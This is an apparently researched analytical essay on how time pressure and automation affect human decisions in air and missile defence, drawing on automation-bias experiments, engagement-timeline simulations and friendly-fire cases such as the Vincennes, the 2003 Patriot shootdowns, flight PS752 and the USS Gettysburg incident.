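A more transparent display might help hurried people by showing them evidence they have no time to look for. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission. With less time, participants judged less accurately when to accept the advice. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making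 During Human-AI Interaction* that these participants also caught fewer of the automation's errors. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time, and people also need time to read an explanation.

Explanations written by language models may do harm even without a deadline. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed an AI's correct predictions more often than its incorrect ones, and they told the two apart best when they saw the prediction alone. Adding an explanation made them rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed. Participants also took much longer when they saw the most persuasive explanations, though this varied greatly from person to person.

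Nobody hurried these participants, so the experiment can't show what effect a deadline would have. It does suggest a problem for anyone with only a minute to decide, because reading a fluent explanation can use up that minute and make a wrong answer more convincing.

People do not always use extra time to check advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice. They chose how long to take, so the extra time may have been a sign of doubt rather than a cause of it. Participants who faced higher stakes thought for longer but tended to defer to the AI's errors slightly more, although that difference was not reliable.

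### Why some people follow more than others

Averages hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues divided their participants into two halves, more and less over-reliant. A participant's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, with or without time pressure.

The half of participants who over-relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without an AI, whether or not they were hurried. When hurried, the more over-reliant half scored higher than unaided people but not higher than the AI. Part of this difference follows from the definition of over-reliance, because people who follow wrong advice lose points. But the pattern largely held when Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their over-reliance in the first half of the session and scored them on the second.

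On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more over-reliant half of participants scored 55% when they saw the machine's recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half did about equally well either way. This comes from an exploratory analysis of one group, so it is more a lead for further work than an established result.

It is hard to identify in advance who will rely too much on machine advice. Standard personality questions, and two questions about how well people perform under time pressure, predicted over-reliance only weakly, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Watching people work under time pressure may be a better test. In the first puzzle experiment, over-reliance in an opening block with time pressure predicted a person's later behaviour, while over-reliance in an opening block without it did not. The group that started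 without time pressure had only 41 people, so the failure to predict might be due to chance. If it is real, an operator who checks the machine's advice carefully in a relaxed exercise could still follow it blindly in an emergency.

Experience appears to help. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the pathologists into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up. The total difference between the lowest and highest bands was 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown. Pathologists who felt confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI a little less, while those who felt confident during the assisted round relied on it more. Only two of the 28 had under five years' experience. The model also covers both good and bad advice, so low reliance could mean healthy doubt or stubbornness.

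### From volunteers to missile crews

Salatino and colleagues tested the participants who most resemble a weapons crew, 36 cadets and officers of the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They played drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios the right answer was clear, and in others an attack would endanger civilians while holding back would endanger allied troops. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without advice from an AI, and if they didn't answer in time the next scenario began.

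Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but they do not report how often participants followed wrong advice. The only effect on decisions that they describe came from the scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the clear-cut cases for attack, 2% of the clear-cut cases against, and 60% of the dilemmas. They felt slightly less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. Someone who feels less responsible might still check the advice just as carefully.

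| Study | Task | Time to decide | Following of wrong advice under more time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Logic puzzles | 60-second clock or none, late answers allowed | Rose from 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | Logic puzzles | 60-second clock or none, late answers allowed | 0.36 to 0.44, a marginal rise |
| Tatasciore and Loft | Assigning uncrewed vehicles | 25 or 12 seconds | Participants caught fewer errors |
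| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells | 10-second countdown or none, late answers allowed | 19 cases in 280 either way |
| Salatino and colleagues | Simulated drone attacks | 15 or 4 seconds, no late answers | Not reported |

The largest measured rise comes from lay people with the most time. When the advice came first, hurried participants in the puzzle experiment spent 41 seconds on each alien, down from 76, and everything they needed to check the advice was on the screen. Time pressure shortened their checking, but they still had more than enough time for one check. A crew whose only independent evidence comes from calling another unit could have too little time for that call even with a full minute left, so the puzzle results may understate the effect on crews.

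Crews also meet wrong advice much less often than participants in the puzzle experiment, whose AI failed to give the best answer 40% of the time, often enough to keep people wary. Salatino and colleagues cite research that links high reliability with over-reliance, so a crew that has seen a system succeed hundreds of times may be less prepared when it fails. This is hard to test in a laboratory because participants see so few failures. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* describes a study of 72 students whose aid was right 95% of the time, which means about five errors in a hundred decisions. If the aid failed only once in a thousand decisions, most participants would see no errors in a hundred.

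The pathologists' results suggest that training may have the opposite effect. But they could look at the tissue themselves, whereas a radar operator usually sees a track that a computer has already processed. The pathologists' deadline was also artificial. Rosbach and colleagues point out that real time pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one. No lives depended on how quickly the pathologists gave their estimates in the experiment.

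The tendency to keep hurrying may apply to crews more directly than any of the percentages do. Swaroop and colleagues saw it after only five minutes of time pressure, in people with only a three-dollar bonus at stake. Crews drill for speed over months. If they develop the same tendency, they may keep deciding in seconds even when they have minutes to assess an aircraft on the screen.

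## Where does the time go between detecting a missile and firing at it?

Much of a missile's flight can be over before the crew that must stop it knows it is coming. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, used public data to calculate the times for several weapons. By their figures, the DF-17, a Chinese hypersonic missile, covers its full range of 2,500 kilometres in about 12 minutes. The main radar on a US Navy ship with the Aegis air-defence system detects targets at about 310 kilometres, a distance the missile crosses in 1.5 minutes, so about ten and a half of the 12 minutes pass before the ship detects it.

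The same study lists a land-based early-warning radar with a range of over 4,800 kilometres. If such a radar could follow the missile from launch and alert the ship at once, the crew would have about eight times as long to respond. Working faster on board would gain less time, because it could save at most 90 seconds.

The ship has to complete several steps in those 90 seconds. The radar detects an object, and a computer joins successive readings into a *track*, which shows where the object is and where it is heading. The computer classifies the track by comparing it with known types of missile and aircraft. The crew or the computer then tries to identify it as friend or foe, using the coded radio challenge, agreed flight corridors and reports from other units. The next step is to choose a weapon that can reach the target in time. Once a person or a preset rule authorises the shot, the launcher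 fires, and the radar shows whether the interceptor hit. If it missed, there may be time to fire another.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake also affects how much time the later steps get. Once a computer has labelled a track a missile, the crew has only as long to check that label as it would have to respond to a real missile. The Patriot crew was in this position with the Tornado.

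### A budget of seventeen steps

Jones and colleagues, students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divided an engagement into 17 steps and simulated it with different amounts of automation. They rated automation from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything. At level 3, the computer offers a few options and a person chooses. At level 5, it proposes an action and a person approves it. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. They first assigned each step a level based on how likely a mistake was and how much harm it would do.

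| Step | What it settles | First level of automation | Raised later to save time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial detection | Is something there? | 10 | No |
| Classify target | What kind of object is it? | 7 | No |
| Update track | Where is it heading? | 10 | No |
| Validate target | Does the track match a threat? | 7 | No |
| Assess friendly forces nearby | Would firing endanger one's own side? | 3 | Yes |
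| Prioritise target | Which threat comes first? | 5 | Yes |
| Select attack option | Which weapon, and how? | 3 | Yes |
| Attack target | Fire? | 5 | Yes |
| Assess status of target | Did the interceptor destroy it? | 7 | Yes |
| Authorise re-attack | Fire again? | 5 | Yes |

(The table leaves out seven steps, such as collecting data and issuing orders, which kept their first levels.)

The simulation covered one threat at a time, flying straight at a constant speed. Sensors always detected it and interceptors always hit it. Each message took a quarter of a second to cross the network, and a weapon fired within a second of the order.

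The students had no measurements of how long people or computers take over each step, so they estimated the times. For people, they divided the 59 minutes that a slow drone would give defenders equally among 17 steps, which came to about three and a half minutes each. For full automation, they divided the DF-17's 1.5 minutes the same way and got about five seconds each. They took the times for partly automated steps from a curve between these two values.

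The students then ran each scenario 1,000 times. People working without automation stopped the drone every time. Against a missile that gave 9.7 minutes, the first set of automation levels failed in every run because the missile arrived while the crew was still choosing how to attack it. When they raised the automation level of six steps, the defence won every run. Against the DF-17, the fully automated defence won 83.5% of runs.

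The results for the drone and the DF-17 are close to circular, because the students had set the step times to fill the time available. The 83.5% is therefore weak evidence of how a real automated system would perform. The 9.7-minute case also depends on the invented curve, but it shows which decisions people lose first. Five of the 17 steps had originally needed a person's choice or approval, and all five were among the six that the students had to automate further. The new automation levels ran from 6 to 10. At level 6, a person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out, so no step still required a person's approval. Jones and colleagues had judged two of these steps, the check for friendly forces and the choice of attack, to be the riskiest to automate.

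They were less worried about classification and gave a false classification the lowest likelihood on their five-point scale, although they noted that the computer would have data on known threats but not on harmless objects. None of the 17 steps is a separate friend-or-foe check, partly because the study excluded aircraft on the assumption that fighters would deal with them. But a crew has to consider aircraft if its computer may mistake one for a missile, as happened in 2003.

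### What happens if the crew does nothing

In manual operation, people decide to fire and give the command, so nothing fires if they do nothing. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had studied the Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two modes that are more automated in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode the operator is in the loop, and the system holds fire unless the operator acts. In automatic mode the operator is on the loop, and the system fires by default, although operators can still abort the interceptor in flight.

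Aegis offers a similar range, from manual firing to an automatic setting in which the ship fires by default, but only at tracks that match the crew's rules. Much of the human decision therefore takes place hours or days earlier, when the crew writes those rules.

The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system that the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once an operator authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran most of the battle. That suited a nuclear war high above any air traffic, but the Patriot works lower down, where it is more likely to mistake one kind of object for another. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode too "brittle" to use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's initial guidance to crews was not to use it, but the mode gained favour when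 the Patriot later took on a role against short-range ballistic missiles.

Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement without stopping it altogether. After the Tornado was lost, commanders improvised one by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This made holding fire the default, but it also turned an order to make the launchers ready into an order to shoot. A director who did not realise this gave the order, and a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18.

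Cowen and Williams, who work for a company that specialises in how people use machines, recommend that operators approve actions rather than step in only when something looks wrong, because approving keeps them engaged (*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, 2021). They make an exception when there is almost no time to act. But automatic fire is most tempting in those cases, so their advice mainly helps crews that have some time.

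### When waiting kills

Hawley has warned about the automatic mode for decades, but he accepts that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for a person to take part in each step. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the new rule was never tested.

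Salvoes leave less time to decide on each missile. Suppose ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 90 seconds, and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only six. Approving the whole group at once would be faster, but the operator would be judging the computer's rule for grouping missiles rather than each target.

Some simple arithmetic shows why firing on doubtful evidence can be reasonable. Let p be the chance that a track is a real missile, M the harm if a real missile gets through, and F the harm from firing by mistake. If the crew has no time for another check and interceptors always work, firing does less harm on average than holding fire when

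p > F / (F + M).

If a missile would kill 50 people and a mistaken shot would kill two, the crew should fire whenever the chance that the target is a real missile is above about 4%. By Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. If the other nine targets were real missiles, that chance was about 82%, and firing at all 11 was better than firing at none.

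But the formula leaves out the option of waiting a little longer, which would probably have saved the Tornado. The value of p also differs between kinds of track. Little else in the sky descends as steeply and as fast as a ballistic missile, whereas the flight paths of aircraft and slower missiles overlap. So the case for automatic fire is strongest against ballistic missiles in airspace without friendly traffic, and much weaker when a crew uses the same setting for everything its radar detects.

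### Where AI is coming in

The US military is now testing AI on the steps between detecting a target and choosing a weapon. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week trial in Las Vegas with software from six companies and one military team. Some tools recognised objects that might call for action, some matched weapons to targets, and others drew up courses of action for commanders. Another program let the tools exchange data, so one could use another's output.

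A mistake in matching weapons to targets is probably the easiest of these to notice, because an operator can check the proposed weapon's known range, and after a bad choice the interceptor may miss while there is still time to fire again. A mistake in ranking threats is harder to see. If the software puts a real missile fortieth on a list, a crew working from the top may never reach it.

The hardest mistakes to catch probably come earlier, when software combines data from several sensors into one track and labels it. This *sensor fusion* usually makes tracks more accurate, but it can also hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose a radar track looks like a missile, but an infrared satellite that should have detected the launch detected nothing. A crew with both readings could use one to question the other. If the software shows only a track labelled "missile", the crew can't see that the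 evidence conflicts. The ranking, the choice of weapon and the deadline will then be based on the label, so they will appear consistent with it.

The last step won't expose this mistake either. After a launch, the crew checks whether the interceptor destroyed its target, not whether the target was hostile, so shooting down a friendly aircraft can look like a success. One remedy is to display the strongest contrary evidence beside the fused track.

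AI can also lengthen a decision window. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) describes a tool that US Air Force special operations used from the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. It converted relevant parts of Top Secret intelligence to the lower Secret level and sent them to aircrews and drone operators to help them avoid Iranian threats. Lieutenant General Michael Conley told a Senate committee that this took two to three seconds, while people had taken 20 to 30 minutes. The tool did not choose targets or fire at them.

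A pilot who hears of a missile battery half an hour sooner has more time to turn away or question the warning. However, people supervised the tool rather than handling each message, so the tool also removed a chance for someone to notice an error. Conley said the service had data showing that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". In the published remarks, he gave no number and did not explain how the service estimated what would have happened without the tool.

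### Firing while the missile's motor still burns

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, but its motors burn only for the first three to five minutes, called the *boost phase*. Hitting it then is attractive because the bright exhaust is easy to see and the missile has not yet released its warhead. The US has tried to build several such defences, but none got past development, according to CSIS's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022). Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reports that a 2003 study by the American Physical Society, the main association of US physicists, found boost-phase interception virtually impossible except in a few limited circumstances.

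The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a timetable for intercepting two North Korean missiles. Sensors would detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and computers would need another 20 seconds to calculate where to aim. For the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, that calculation would be finished 45 seconds after launch. Interceptors would have to reach the Hwasong-15 within 285 seconds of its launch and the Hwasong-18 within 165, or 10 to 25 seconds sooner to protect Alaska or the northern states. The report concludes that interceptors would have to fire almost automatically, with no time for a decision.

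A country could give a person more time to decide by putting more interceptors in orbit. Physicists estimated how many the US would need with and without a 30-second pause for that decision.

| North Korean missiles launched together | Interceptors needed with no decision time | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
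| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The numbers rise quickly because an interceptor that leaves later covers less of the Earth. The area it can cover grows roughly with the square of the distance it can fly before the deadline. The model interceptor takes about 40 seconds to reach full speed, so it loses the equivalent of 20 seconds at that speed. Against the Hwasong-15, it has the equivalent of 200 seconds at full speed, or 170 after a 30-second pause. The number needed should therefore rise by a factor of (200/170)², or about 1.4, which matches the estimate for four missiles. Against the Hwasong-18, the pause cuts the equivalent flight time from 100 seconds to 70, so the number should about double, compared with the physicists' figure of 2.25 times.

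The physicists put the initial cost of the 400-interceptor system at $8 billion to $13 billion. If cost rises in proportion, giving someone 30 seconds to consider a single Hwasong-15 would add $2 billion to $3 billion. Sorting real launches from false ones could take longer, and an enemy could launch decoy rockets to confuse the system. If the system fired automatically at a decoy, it might have no interceptor in range for a real missile launched moments later. The physicists think better sensors and machine learning might gain some time, but nobody has yet worked out how much.

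These estimates bear on Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. His order called for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept", according to Stein, Lewis and Lair's critique of the plan, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the $185 billion programme, would now do without these interceptors if industry can't supply them at an affordable price, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. Twelve contenders had passed the first of four milestones by August 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). The Pentagon will decide on production only after companies show that the idea is feasible.

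It is less clear who would authorise a shot. Defense One (2025) reported that officials had raised AI-enabled fire control for Golden Dome with industry but gave no details of how it would work in practice. Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, not the government, described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The government appears to have made no public statement on whether a person would have to approve each launch, or how long that person would have. On the physicists' timetable, requiring approval for a boost-phase shot would mean paying for a larger constellation, so the choice would have to come early in the design.

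### The false alarm of September 1983

A nuclear early-warning system also detects and classifies missiles, but its final step is a report to people who may order retaliation. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more (Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false.

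Petrov had two reasons for doubt. He had been trained to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five, and he had no confirmation from radar or from the telescopes that watched for launches. The missing radar signal was weak evidence in the first minutes, because a ground radar can't see a missile until it rises above the horizon. So he relied heavily on knowing what an attack should look like, and that reasoning would have failed if the Americans had launched a small first strike.

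How long he had is less certain. According to most press accounts, he decided in about five minutes. He had at most the missiles' flight time, which was under half an hour, and his superiors would have needed some of that.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a research site on Russia's arsenal, accepts Petrov's account of the night and praises his judgement but disputes the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, so Petrov could contradict it but not hold it back. At least three more command centres stood between him and a decision to act, and the site argues that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. Even if none had, it says, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces. Soviet forces were built to survive an attack and then retaliate, and would have waited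 for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching.

But Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear strategy, believed that leaders who were told an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. The date of the episode is not quite settled, since one semi-official Russian account places it in July, perhaps by mistake.

The main disagreement is over whether the leadership had to decide before the missiles landed. If Blair was right, a confident false report from Petrov could have started a war, because his superiors would have had almost no time to check it. If Soviet forces could wait for explosions before deciding, they would have learned that the alarm was false within half an hour, when nothing arrived. A missile-defence crew can't wait to see whether a missile lands, because it has to intercept the missile before then.

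## What happened when air-defence crews had minutes or seconds?

Air-defence crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft several times after mistaking them for attackers. In the best-documented cases, they had from under a minute to about four minutes to decide. Each time, evidence of the mistake was on the crew's own screens or held by another unit. In some cases, more time would probably have revealed it. In others, the crew misread the information they had or relied on equipment that had stopped working.

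### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving at their ship. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship was one of the first with the Aegis system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported that it was military and descending. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, largely supports this. The recorded data showed that the airliner climbed steadily along a commercial route and answered the coded radio challenge as civilian aircraft do, but the crew had to work out from these data what the aircraft was. One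 operator also picked up a code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, that the crew associated with F-14s.

According to the inquiry, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire. An operator can read an altitude in a few seconds, so there was time for several checks. But the display showed altitude only as a number, so operators had to compare readings from memory to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain was also directing the fight against the gunboats and relied on his team's reports. The false report that the aircraft was descending came from the same people he would have asked to check it.

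The crew expected an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and Kahn and colleagues note that intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. The inquiry concluded that stress may have led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit their expectations. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, who had the same few minutes but was not fighting gunboats, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat to his ship.

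An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025), a radio reporting network, that what appears on a screen can be deceptive, in a discussion of the Vincennes case. On the inquiry's evidence, the ship's data were correct, so a more accurate computer would have made little difference, although a clearer display might have. More time would have helped only if someone had doubted the first report and read the altitude again.

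### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

In March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after their computer mislabelled it. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Some later accounts say less than ten seconds, but the board's figure is the better one.

The crew had time for quick checks, but few of them worked. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted radio challenge. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have it loaded. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it had no direct links to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself.

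The board thought better links would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose equipment had failed. Extra time would probably have saved the Tornado even with all the other faults, because the computer would probably have corrected its label for the aircraft as the flight path changed.

In early April 2003 a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The computer had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators. The error weakens the case for automatic fire against ballistic missiles, because it shows that the computer can mistake an aircraft for one, though the two fly differently.

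The public summary of a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, does not give the time this second crew had. According to the summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Confusion between people also contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, as the misunderstood launch order shows.

The Army could have prepared both crews better for a wrong label. Hawley reports that the Patriot's computer had sometimes misclassified tracks in operational tests. Developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and operators did not learn about it in training. A person with a minute to decide can't work out how reliable a label is, so they need to know beforehand. These crews had learned to assume that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

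### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Even a computer that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. During the 30 days of the campaign that the Defense Science Board reviewed, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,500 for each missile.

Suppose that the computer detects every missile and mislabels one sortie in 1,000 as a missile. Crews would then see 9 true alarms and 41 false ones, so 41 of the 50 alarms, or 82%, would be false. If f is the share of sorties that the computer mislabels, the share of alarms that are false is

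41,000f / (41,000f + 9).

| Share of sorties mislabelled | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

These error rates are invented. For the Army's real record, Hawley puts the fratricide rate at 18%, or two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The 18% in the example with one error in 1,000 sorties matches this only by coincidence, because it is the share of hypothetical alarms that come from an enemy.

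The two shootdowns imply that the computer mislabelled aircraft in at least one in about 20,000 sorties. The true rate could be much higher, because the public figures leave out any case in which a crew saw a false label and held fire.

Counting sorties also understates the opportunities for error. About 60 Patriot units were in the field, and one flight could pass several of them. If every unit had observed every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false labels. The Defense Science Board makes the same point and puts the number of observations "in the millions".

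Even when most alarms are false, a crew with no time to check may save more lives by firing. In the earlier example, a missile kills 50 people and a mistaken shot kills two. Firing at all 50 tracks would kill 82 people by mistake, but holding fire would let the missiles kill 450. If a quick friend-or-foe check cleared 95% of the friendly aircraft and none of the missiles, about two false alarms would remain, and mistaken shots would kill about four people instead of 82.

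This makes the failure of that check in Iraq especially serious. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system "performed very poorly", and that the problem had already appeared in many training exercises. When friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a crew can infer little from silence, but a crew that does not know about the failures may still treat it as a sign of an enemy.

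### A radar with the wrong bearing

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but it left its airspace open to civilian flights. A few hours later, an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 with two missiles shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

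Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had not realigned its radar after the unit moved, so its bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's main airport seemed, on the operator's screen, to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator reported the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired the first missile roughly 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft, without the approval that the rules required. Before the investigators reported, a Revolutionary Guards commander had said publicly that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

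Checking the direction of flight for longer would not have helped much, because each new reading would have contained the same error. The aircraft's climb was a better clue, since an incoming missile would be unlikely to gain height steadily as it neared its target. The coordination centre could have provided independent evidence, but only over a working link. Another few minutes might have let the operator try the call again or find another way to reach the centre.

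This account comes from Iran, whose forces fired the missiles. Canada, which lost many citizens on the flight, commissioned its own forensic review. The review found no evidence of premeditation, but it criticised gaps in Iran's explanation and blamed Iranian authorities for leaving the airspace open. Closing it would have removed the risk before any operator had to decide in seconds.

### A cruiser and its own carrier's jets

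Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg was responsible for the carrier group's air defence. That evening the group had carried out its first strike on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and had then spent hours fending off Houthi drones and cruise missiles.

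The Gettysburg's crew had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It was actually a refuelling aircraft preparing to land. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), citing the Navy's redacted investigation, reports that the jet was flying at 300 knots, had descended to about 2,000 feet and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Both of the jet's crew members ejected and survived.

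Published times for the shooting differ slightly. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, puts the detection of the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and the first launch at 23:24. Air Force Times places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26. TWZ's "shortly before 2 a.m. local time" fits neither account, because 23:23 GMT is 2:23 a.m. in the Red Sea. The sources give times only to the minute, so the crew may have had anywhere from much less than a minute to about three minutes between detection and the first launch.

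Landing a helicopter had probably shortened that window. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg had to reduce its radar coverage for the landing and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its radar also had problems.

But some of the information that could have saved the jets had existed for hours. The carrier had sent more of its aircraft to defend the group than the cruiser's captain expected, and the Gettysburg's observers believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Shukla says the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the mission briefing, without the plan for the defending fighters. To someone who believes no friendly aircraft are in the air, any unidentified track will look like an enemy. An accurate list of aircraft still flying would have corrected that belief without taking any of the final minutes.

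The identification system should have given a quick warning. It failed an average of 11 times a day in the week before the shooting and five more times in the last five hours. The crew did not report those five failures to their superiors. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know that the system was malfunctioning. They saw the jets as unknown contacts, despite "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly. TWZ reports that the Navy later found that other ships also had the software fault behind the identification problems, and that it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

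Other people in the carrier group recognised the mistake almost at once. At 23:25 the group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that had been labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio.

The group used *command by negation*, which put the Gettysburg's superiors on the loop. The cruiser could fire unless one of them stopped it. The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, leaving little time for an order to hold fire. According to Air Force Times, the officer in charge of the group's watch gave no such order for almost five minutes. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

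The second jet's crew watched the missile pass one or two plane-lengths behind them and explode in the water. AP reported instead that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. If that is right, someone on the cruiser intervened after the launch, at the last opportunity.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), but they also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully, and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the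 previous 45 days with the carrier.

### Two services with similar machines

The Patriot and Aegis have similar ranges of operating modes, so Kahn and colleagues compare them to see how much the organisation around a machine matters. They describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human.

In guidance from 2002, the Army told Patriot crews to use automatic engagement by default. Hawley describes a culture that prized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The official inquiries he cites criticised training for consisting of "rote drills". Crews came to believe they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

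Hawley puts little blame on the operators for this. The general who commissioned his study complained of "absolute trust in automation", but Hawley concludes that the operators largely did what the Army had trained them to do. Over 25 years, engineers had gradually automated the Patriot until its crews were supervising a computer instead of working the controls themselves, but the Army did not change its training to match.

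Aegis crews did more of the identification themselves. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the system could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that friend-or-foe equipment may be faulty, and tells crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

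So under the manual, crews were to distrust the equipment only when they had time to do something about it. With less time, they were to treat a missing reply as a sign of attack, whether the fault lay with the aircraft or their own ship. Public accounts of the Gettysburg shooting do not say whether such a rule was in force in 2024, but the result was the same, as the crew fired on unknown contacts that were friendly.

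The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar machines very differently, but not which approach is safer. To judge that, we would need to know how many tracks each service assessed and how many were friendly. The services also faced different threats, and a handful of shootdowns over 36 years is too few to compare rates. A month after Kahn and colleagues published their study in November 2024, a Navy crew made the mistake that the study had associated with the Army.

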